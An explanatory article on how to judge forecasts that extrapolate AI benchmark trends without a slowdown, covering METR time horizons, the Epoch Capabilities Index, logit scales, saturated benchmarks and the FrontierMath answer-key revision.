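# Limits of fitting a trend line to benchmark results, and how to judge a forecast that assumes no slowdown

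## What a forecast with no slowdown claims

A no-slowdown forecast is a prediction that some measure of AI ability will keep rising at the same rate as it has so far. The forecaster plots past results against time, fits a straight line and reads off the line's value in a later year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) points out that many of the leading developers have committed to choosing their safety precautions according to what their models can measurably do. A forecast can help the people preparing those precautions estimate how much time they have.

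The past results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI models, in the simplest case by counting the tasks each model gets right. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the researcher David Rein says that models usually do poorly on a new benchmark at first, then developers improve them until the best models score 100%, or as near to it as errors in the questions allow. Researchers call this stage saturation, and the scores then no longer distinguish the top models from one another. Forecasters mostly follow frontier models, which are those that scored higher on release than every earlier model.

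Because the tasks in one benchmark tend to be of similar difficulty, a single benchmark gives only a few years of useful data, and sometimes only months. A longer trend line needs a measure that can compare the weakest models with the strongest. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

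### Why a straight line can mean exponential growth

METR's line is straight only because METR draws it on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 6 to 12, because both are doublings. On an ordinary axis, the step from 1 hour to 2 would be as tall as the step from 11 to 12.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for five well-known models: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5, all from OpenAI, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On a linear axis 12 centimetres tall, GPT-4 would be less than a millimetre above zero. On a logarithmic axis, all five are easy to tell apart.

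In symbols, a quantity that starts at h₀ and doubles every d months stands at h₀ × 2^(T/d) after T months. Taking logarithms gives

ln h = ln h₀ + (ln 2 / d) × T

which is a straight line in T with slope ln 2 / d. A straight line on a logarithmic axis is therefore exponential growth, and anyone who knows its slope knows its doubling time, d.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human. METR introduced the measure in March 2025.

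Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about 3 seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a tool for back-testing trades run many times faster takes 8 hours. METR hired skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours, for example, is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

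AI models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at roughly human performance.

Each model now has a record on tasks of known length, and it generally does well on the short ones and badly on the long ones. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to that record:

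p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

Take an invented model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.86, as an illustration. The formula gives it a 77% chance on a half-hour task and a 23% chance on an 8-hour one. Its 80% horizon is the length at which β(ln h − ln t) equals ln 4, and that works out at 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The gap is realistic: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. (This S-curve describes one model on tasks of different lengths. Some doubters propose an S-curve for progress over the years, which is a separate use of the same shape.)

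Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithms of the horizons of 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025 against their release dates and fitted a straight line. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 had one of 110 minutes, a difference of nearly twelve doublings. The line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate made almost no difference to the slope.

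METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies from task to task, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

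### From seven months to less than four

METR revised its measurements in January 2026, under the name Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The new suite had 228 tasks, 31 of them 8 hours or longer, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days on both suites, once METR had added the models of 2025 to the old one, though the new trend line uses old estimates for the three earliest models. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. Changing the tasks and some of the models had therefore shortened the recent doubling times by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

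METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

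A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days that TH1.1 gave for models since 2024. The difference is poor evidence of a slowdown, because the tasks changed between the two estimates and the January revision had already changed the figure by 20 days or more.

Within one suite, the slope is much steadier than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A forecast needs a starting level as well as a slope, so an error in that level would move the forecast date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which is a little over four months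 at 3.6 months per doubling.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does without human working times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They give every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and they predict each score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer adjusts the capabilities and difficulties together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the 1,324 real scores, which come from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models were tested on only some of the benchmarks, but the scores of models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one make it possible to compare an old model tested only on the easy one with a new model tested only on the hard one.

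The fit uses neither release dates nor compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training and running models), so the method doesn't force capability to rise steadily with time. Frontier capability still rose steadily, by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The units are arbitrary, and the ECI uses a rescaled version of them. On the ECI scale, Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

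The ECI trend is straight on an ordinary axis, while the time horizon trend is straight on a logarithmic one. The two trends are consistent with each other, since Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in step with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). A gain of a fixed number of ECI points a year then corresponds to a fixed doubling time for the time horizon.

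### Measure, scale, slope and date

Someone who forecasts no slowdown claims that a specific measure, on a specific scale, will keep a specific slope until a specific date. If the forecast leaves out any of these four, nobody can tell afterwards whether it was right.

For a time horizon the arithmetic is short:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ start)

Suppose the target is a working month, which Kwa and colleagues put at 167 hours, and the start is 16 hours, the level above which METR called its measurements unreliable in May 2026. The ratio is about 10.4, which is 3.4 doublings. At seven months each they take about 24 months, and at 3.6 months each about 12. The other published slopes give other dates:

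| Estimate | Models in the trend | Doubling time | Months from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 23 |
| METR, TH1.1 | since 2019, with old estimates for the earliest | 196 days | 22 |
| METR, TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 15 |
| METR, TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 10 |
| November 2026 update, from Faisal | recent frontier models | about 3.6 months | 12 |

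All five rows assume no slowdown, yet the slowest takes more than twice as long as the fastest. The forecast also depends on the starting point. If recent models have reached a 40-hour working week, only 2.1 doublings remain before a month-long horizon, which would take seven or eight months at 3.6 months per doubling. When Kwa and colleagues extended their trend in 2025, they expected models to reach a month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

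The choice of scale can matter more than either. Suppose the horizon has just risen from 8 hours to 16 in 3.6 months. A forecaster who extends the slope on a logarithmic axis expects the horizon to reach 167 hours in about 12 more months. One who extends it on a linear axis, adding 8 hours every 3.6 months, expects that to take 68 months. Both can fairly claim to have assumed no slowdown, so the phrase means little until the forecaster names the scale.

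The forecast does not include an explanation of why the measure has been rising. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their own extrapolation leaves out whatever drives the trend. The forecaster assumes that those drivers, whatever they are, will keep having the same combined effect until the target date, and assumes nothing about what happens afterwards.

### Two ways to disagree

The most common reply is "it will slow down". With no date attached, this is almost certainly true, because nothing physical grows exponentially forever. It is also compatible with every row of the table. The horizon could reach a working month in 2027 and a working year in 2028, then level off, and the reply would still be right. No result by any particular date could count against it. The reply is a reason to put less than full confidence in the trend line, but it gives no basis for deciding how much less, or from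 when.

A doubter can go further and offer a competing model, meaning another forecast of the same quantity with its own curve or mechanism, dates and probabilities. The curve might be logistic, or something simpler. Suppose a doubter expects each doubling to take 1.3 times as long as the one before, beginning with 3.6 months (the numbers are invented). Going from 16 hours to 32 then takes 3.6 months, from 32 to 64 takes 4.7 and from 64 to 128 takes 6.1. The horizon reaches 167 hours after about 17 months, compared with 12 on the straight line. After one year, the straight line gives 161 hours and the doubter's curve gives 98. The doubter might add a 70% probability that the measured horizon will then be below 130 hours, which is a prediction that can fail within a year.

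One measurement may not be enough to decide between 98 and 161 hours. Lee reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which is proportionally much wider than that gap. A no-slowdown forecast also needs a probability, because a trend line that gives only a date is no easier to score than the bare claim that "it will slow down".

Someone judging a no-slowdown forecast does best to start with the vertical axis, since a slope means little if equal steps on the axis represent very unequal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models get from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The next check is whether the test still has tasks hard enough for the newest models, since otherwise scores may flatten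 while the models keep improving. Even if it does, the data may contain more than one trend, so the forecaster has to justify the choice of slope. The forecast also needs error bars on that slope and some allowance for a slowdown from an unforeseen cause. The person judging the forecast can then draw a rival curve and ask whether the known causes of progress, such as spending on compute, give any reason to expect it. Recording both forecasts in advance allows them to be compared with later results.

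## Checking what the vertical axis measures

Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 50% two years ago, 73% a year ago and 88% today. The score rose 23 points in the first year and only 15 in the second, so progress seems to be slowing. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the three scores anyway gets 108% for next year, which is impossible.

Both problems come from using percentages. No score can pass 100%, so gains must shrink near the top even if the models are improving as fast as before. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), has no upper limit. The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of success, which are 1 to 1 at 50%, 2.7 to 1 at 73% and 7.3 to 1 at 88%. Their logarithms are almost exactly 0, 1 and 2. Progress has been steady on this scale, and extending the straight line gives 3 for next year, which is a score of 95%.

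The logit also has a simple connection with the time horizon. METR's fitted curve, rearranged, is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t), so h = t × e^(logit/β)

For tasks of a fixed length t, adding 1 to the logit therefore multiplies the time horizon h by e^(1/β), whatever the score was before. With β = 0.86, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, the multiple is 3.2. If every task in the invented benchmark takes a person one hour, the results look like this:

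| | Score | Points gained | Odds of success | Logit | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 50% | | 1 to 1 | 0 | 1 hour |
| A year ago | 73% | 23 | 2.7 to 1 | 1 | 3.2 hours |
| Today | 88% | 15 | 7.4 to 1 | 2 | 10 hours |
| Next year (forecast) | 95% | 7 | 20 to 1 | 3 | 33 hours |

Progress across the same models on the same tasks could appear to be slowing when measured by scores, steady when measured by logits, and exponential when measured by time horizons.

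The conversion is exact only if β is the same for every model. METR's original method fits a separate β to each, but a version with a single shared β predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of the 12 measures that Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen tried. Real benchmarks also mix short and long tasks, so the logit of an overall score is only a rough guide to the time horizon.

Other S-shaped curves would do almost as well as the logistic one. If the forecaster converts the same three scores with the normal distribution's curve instead, next year's forecast is 96% rather than 95%. Four years from now, though, the logistic version predicts one failure in about 400 attempts, and the normal version one in about 5,000. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time, using a collection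 of mathematical programming problems. The two curves gave almost the same ranking of models and similar horizons. A forecast for the next year or so can still be useful if the curve is slightly wrong, but one that depends on very high reliability may not be.

### Why no scale is the true one

Logits are convenient, but there is no reason to think they measure ability more accurately than percentages do. A test can show which of two models did better, but not how much more able it is, because gaining another ten points might take a small improvement or a large one. The results are consistent with any rescaling of the axis that keeps the models in the same order, and some rescaling of this kind will turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line.

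The ECI and the time horizon, for example, show nearly the same trend on different scales. The ECI's straight line suggests steady improvement and the time horizon's exponential curve suggests an explosion, but a forecaster can calculate the second from the first without learning anything new about AI. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam gives the rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year then amounts to a doubling every 4.3 months, and OpenAI's internal figure of 16.4 points a year amounts to one every 3.7 months.

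*How to game the METR plot* points out that anyone who accepts the logistic curve can predict METR's time horizon trend from the models' accuracy on its main set of tasks alone. A fairly steady rise in the share of tasks solved becomes exponential growth when METR converts it to hours.

Hours and ECI points both give strange results as measures of ability, even though hours may seem the more natural unit. Lee notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Measured in hours, those two months brought as much progress as the whole history of AI up to GPT-5.2. ECI points have the opposite problem. By Naam's rule of thumb, going from half-minute tasks to 4-minute tasks is worth about as many points as going from 12-hour tasks to 96-hour ones, because each is three doublings, but an employer who pays by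 the hour would hardly consider those gains equal.

The exponential growth in time horizons may come from how human working time increases with difficulty. A fluent speaker can translate a sentence in seconds, while a beginner with a dictionary and a grammar book might need an hour. If human working time grows exponentially as a task gets harder for the person doing it, then a model whose ability rises in equal steps will have an exponentially growing time horizon. The ECI's units also depend on an assumption. Ho and colleagues used the logistic curve to turn scores into capabilities, and a different curve would have spaced the models differently.

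Whether AI is "improving exponentially", "accelerating" or "twice as capable as last year" depends on the axis, and nobody has an axis that measures ability itself. Redrawing the graph on a different axis doesn't change a forecast of when a model will reach a particular score or complete a particular task. If a forecaster's curve reaches a 167-hour horizon in December 2027, it still reaches that target in the same month when the graph is redrawn in ECI points, because the curve and the target are converted together.

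The forecaster still has to choose a scale for the vertical axis before drawing the line, because the forecast date depends on it. On a good scale for forecasting, past progress has been straight, and lines through early results have predicted later ones. That record is a reason to keep using the scale for a while, even if equal steps on it don't represent equal amounts of anything.

### Whether each doubling is equally hard

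METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen tested this in October 2026 on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that had to rise with human time but could rise faster in some places than in others:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is a model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI and is the same for all models. A second version gave each task its own difficulty, scattered around the curve. It also allowed for a model's repeated attempts at a task tending to end the same way. All the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's formula would predict if they were independent.

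The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. This is why models get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from a 30-minute horizon to a 5-hour one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's time horizon normally doubles every 4 months, but in the flat stretch each doubling requires only a fifth of the usual gain in ability. If ability keeps growing at the same rate, the horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 in under 3 months instead of the usual 13. A forecaster who took the slope from that stretch would greatly overestimate how fast the horizon grows afterwards.

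The evidence for the flat stretch is fairly good. Fithian and Nguyen split the tasks into 79 families, fitted their statistical models to four-fifths of them and predicted results on the rest. Both versions beat the logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the new curves would change little in a forecast that starts from recent models.

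The flat stretch doesn't undo METR's trend either. The fitting doesn't use release dates, and Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their estimates of ability, α, to fit METR's graph, the points almost matched METR's own (R² = 0.996), more closely than the new time horizons do. METR's formula uses each model's results on tasks of every length, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on its estimate of overall ability. The graph seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, but with labels in minutes that are wrong for some of the older models.

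Longer tasks are a bigger worry for a forecaster. The longest tasks in METR's suite take humans only about 30 hours, and Fithian and Nguyen point out that difficulty may not keep rising in step with the logarithm of human time beyond that. If the difficulty curve has another flat stretch between 30 hours and a working month (167 hours), the time horizon could jump to a month with little improvement in the models, while a steep stretch could stall the horizon even if the models improve as fast as before. A forecast of a month-long horizon extends both the trend in ability and the conversion from ability to hours, but there is data only for the trend in ability.

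Even below 30 hours, the lengths assigned to the longest tasks are partly guesswork. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks that METR puts at 8 hours or more have lengths based on timed human attempts. Errors in these lengths could change the trend line's level or its slope. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28 to 47%, which moves a forecast date by one or two months if the doubling time is 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler also points out a possible bias that could change the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, they would have finished sooner, making the long tasks look shorter than they are. The best models' time horizons would then be too low, and growth would be faster than METR's line suggests. Testing for this requires data that METR hasn't published.

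### Benchmark tasks and real work

A scale can be regular and still measure the wrong thing. Lee observes that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas tasks at work often depend on one another, involve other people and change along the way. Colleagues may also disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Witkin relies partly on METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real ones: a program scores every task, none involves working or competing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes.

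Criticism of this sort gives good reason to expect AI to do worse at real work than on benchmarks. A forecaster also needs to know whether the gap is changing. Let g be the gap, meaning the benchmark time horizon divided by the time horizon on real work. If g is constant, the two trends are parallel lines on a logarithmic axis, and real work lags behind the benchmark by

delay = doubling time × log₂ g

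A constant tenfold gap, for instance, means a delay of 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the gap itself doubles every m months, real work has a lower slope, and its doubling time d′ is longer than the benchmark's doubling time d:

1/d′ = 1/d − 1/m

If the time horizon on a benchmark doubles every 3.6 months, and its ratio to the time horizon on real work doubles every year, the time horizon on real work doubles every 5.1 months. A constant ratio delays every forecast date by the same amount, while a growing ratio delays later dates more.

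METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), has some evidence that the gap between benchmark tasks and real work is mostly in how well models perform, rather than how fast they improve. METR's researchers rated their tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work awkward. Models did much worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This is only partly reassuring, because even the messiest tasks had to be ones a program could score.

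For some kinds of work, the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to its difficulty. METR extended its method to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), correcting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and for tasks that people often fail. Fithian and Nguyen report that METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. They add that Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon for such work would be close to meaningless, and a forecaster would do better to track success rates.

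### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

In November 2026, Naam compared benchmark-based time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam estimated from the usage data that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The companies' ECI scores implied horizons 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly 9 hours and 6 hours. The horizon in the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

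If those gaps are constant, they delay a forecast by 18 or 19 months at 3.6 months per doubling, and by about three years at seven months per doubling. Part of each gap may also come from differences in how human time is estimated. METR's task lengths are based on the time a generally skilled programmer who is new to the task would take, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, and the difference is tenfold, the gaps shrink to factors of about 3 and 4, or six to seven months of progress at the faster rate.

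Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for the ambiguous or impossible tasks that researchers sometimes give AI, and for occasional failures of the tools it relies on. Failures like these affect an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. For example, a hypothetical model might have a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 96 minutes. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, its measured 50% horizon would fall by about a third, to 5.3 hours. Its measured 80% horizon would fall by four fifths, to 19 minutes, because the model would have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. The size of Naam's gaps therefore depends heavily on how many flawed tasks the adjustment allows for.

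The benchmark figures are also estimates. Naam inferred the 9 hours and 6 hours from the loose relationship between ECI scores and 80% horizons, and METR did not measure them for these companies' models. The comparison is still good evidence of a large gap in level, because AI would do worse on company work than on benchmarks even if both estimates were off several-fold.

Naam also believes that the gap is growing, which would mean a lower slope. Google's data cover only one period, so the evidence for this comes from OpenAI's data, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But at 3.6 months per doubling, the expected growth over those four months was only a factor of 2.2, and a modest change in the kinds of task could hide that much growth.

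OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates over a longer period, from March to October, for tasks that agents finished without human help:

| Estimated human time | March | October | Rise in points | Ratio | Rise in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 2.7 | 1.28 |

The shorter tasks improved slightly more in percentage points, and the longer ones improved more by the other two measures.

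These four rates are enough for a rough estimate of the slope. If the tasks in each row are as long as the geometric mean of their range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than the latest benchmark estimate but faster than METR's original seven months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, which agrees with Naam. On METR's own tasks, by contrast, the two horizons have grown at almost the same rate.

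But the 80% figures are uncertain, because the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. They also depend on how many tasks are flawed. If 15% of the tasks were impossible in both months (again an invented share), the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks doubled in seven months, from 17 minutes to 34. OpenAI's data give some support to a lower slope at high reliability, but a forecaster would need to know the share of impossible tasks before relying on it.

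The tasks may also have changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. The success rate will rise if researchers learn which jobs suit an agent, and fall if they start handing over harder jobs, in which case the true slope will be steeper than the measured one. Unlike data from real work, a fixed benchmark avoids this problem.

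Success also varies widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The rate was 72% for technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. The difference between 79% and 25% is 2.4 logits, about twice what the agents gained in seven months. At that pace, the weakest category would need 13 to 16 months to reach 79%. This assumes that it improves as fast as the average, which can't be checked with a breakdown for a single period.

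### Judgment and freelance work

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

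Judgment might improve more slowly than coding because it is harder to train with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Developers have used this method to make models better at coding and mathematics. It works well when a program can check the answer, but much less well when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Someone whose forecast depends on AI making such choices can't simply assume that this ability will improve as fast as coding.

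METR has only one round of results so far, which can establish a level for judgment but not a slope. On the test-design task, the success rate of zero also has no logit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The score would stay at zero until the first useful design appeared, even if the designs got much better before then.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to addressing the critics' objections because it tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) and reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

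In October 2025 AI could already complete many software tasks that take people hours, but it failed on nearly every freelance project. Its success rate on freelance projects has since risen by 3.3 logits, or about 0.25 a month, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 a month for the tasks in OpenAI's table. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can progress on benchmarks without getting better at paid work, and it doesn't suggest that AI is improving more slowly on freelance projects than on the tasks METR uses.

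The exact slope is much less certain, because it depends on which model supplies the last point. Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, and using that as the endpoint makes the rise 2.3 logits instead of 3.3. The forecast also depends on the scale. If the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% continues for another 13 months, a straight line in percentage points reaches 80% and one in logits reaches 95%. If the score itself grew exponentially, it would pass 100% in about four months.

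## Telling a test that has run out from progress that has slowed

Plotting logits corrects for scores bunching up near 100%, but it can't restore differences that a saturated test no longer measures. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores of six recent models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores lie between 92.6% and 96.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash comes second. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the same six models score between 19.1% and 57.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash comes last. The two tests require different skills, which may explain the change in order, but GPQA Diamond no longer has room to show a large difference between models.

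### Wrong answer keys

Many benchmarks have a ceiling below 100% because some of their official answers are wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for a share m of the questions, and a model never happens to give the same wrong answer. If its true error rate is e, then

measured error = m + (1 − m) × e

If m is 5% and the true error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the measured error rate falls from 14.5% to about 6%. The model makes a tenth as many mistakes as before but appears to make about two fifths as many. Converting accuracy to logits doesn't solve the problem, because the true logit rises by 2.4 and the measured one by only 1.0. If the true error rate then fell to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall only to 5.1%.

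If m is known, dividing the score by 1 − m undoes the effect, but at high scores a small mistake in m greatly changes the estimated error rate. A measured score of 94% implies a true error rate of about 1% if m is 5%, and about 2% if m is 4%. It is safer to have experts inspect the answers marked wrong. If m is 5%, mistakes in the answer key account for about a third of these when the true error rate is 10%, and about five sixths when it is 1%.

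### The revision of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best score was then about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

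Those two scores come from different versions of the test. After OpenAI found more errors than expected, Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check them. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. The revised version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, including two public examples that don't count toward the score.

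Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's scores before the corrections as 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists the same model at 82% and 59% on the corrected problems.

The formula for wrong keys accounts for most of the jump. If none of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems could earn a point, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old version. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, about 60% of that maximum, so its predicted score on the corrected version is about 60%. The same calculation for Tiers 1–3, where 128 of 300 problems were faulty, predicts 87%. Both predictions are slightly too high, perhaps because models could still earn points on some faulty problems.

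Most of the rise on Tier 4 was still real. Scores on the old version had already climbed to 13% for GPT-5 Pro (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). The rise from 5% to 38% on the old version is a gain of 2.4 logits, and the rise from 59% to 97.6% on the new one is a gain of 3.3. Comparing 5% directly with 97.6% gives 6.6 logits instead of the combined 5.8, which overstates the progress by about 15%.

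OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, but the results don't suggest that this gave its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others. Anthropic had no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

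GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% on Tier 4 means it solved 40 of 41 problems. If the problems are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 87% to 99.9%, a range of more than 5 logits. The score can show that the model is very good at problems of this kind, but it isn't a usable point for a trend line. Even a model with a tenth of the error rate could solve only one more problem.

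### When the test's limit looks like the models' limit

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) examined how many problems in Tiers 1–3 models could solve with repeated attempts. GPT-5 solved 29% in one attempt. The first doubling of attempts added 5.4 percentage points, but the fifth added only 1.5, bringing the total to 46%. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. All the models it had tested had together solved 57% of the problems, and it estimated that this combined total would level off below 70% however many attempts they made.

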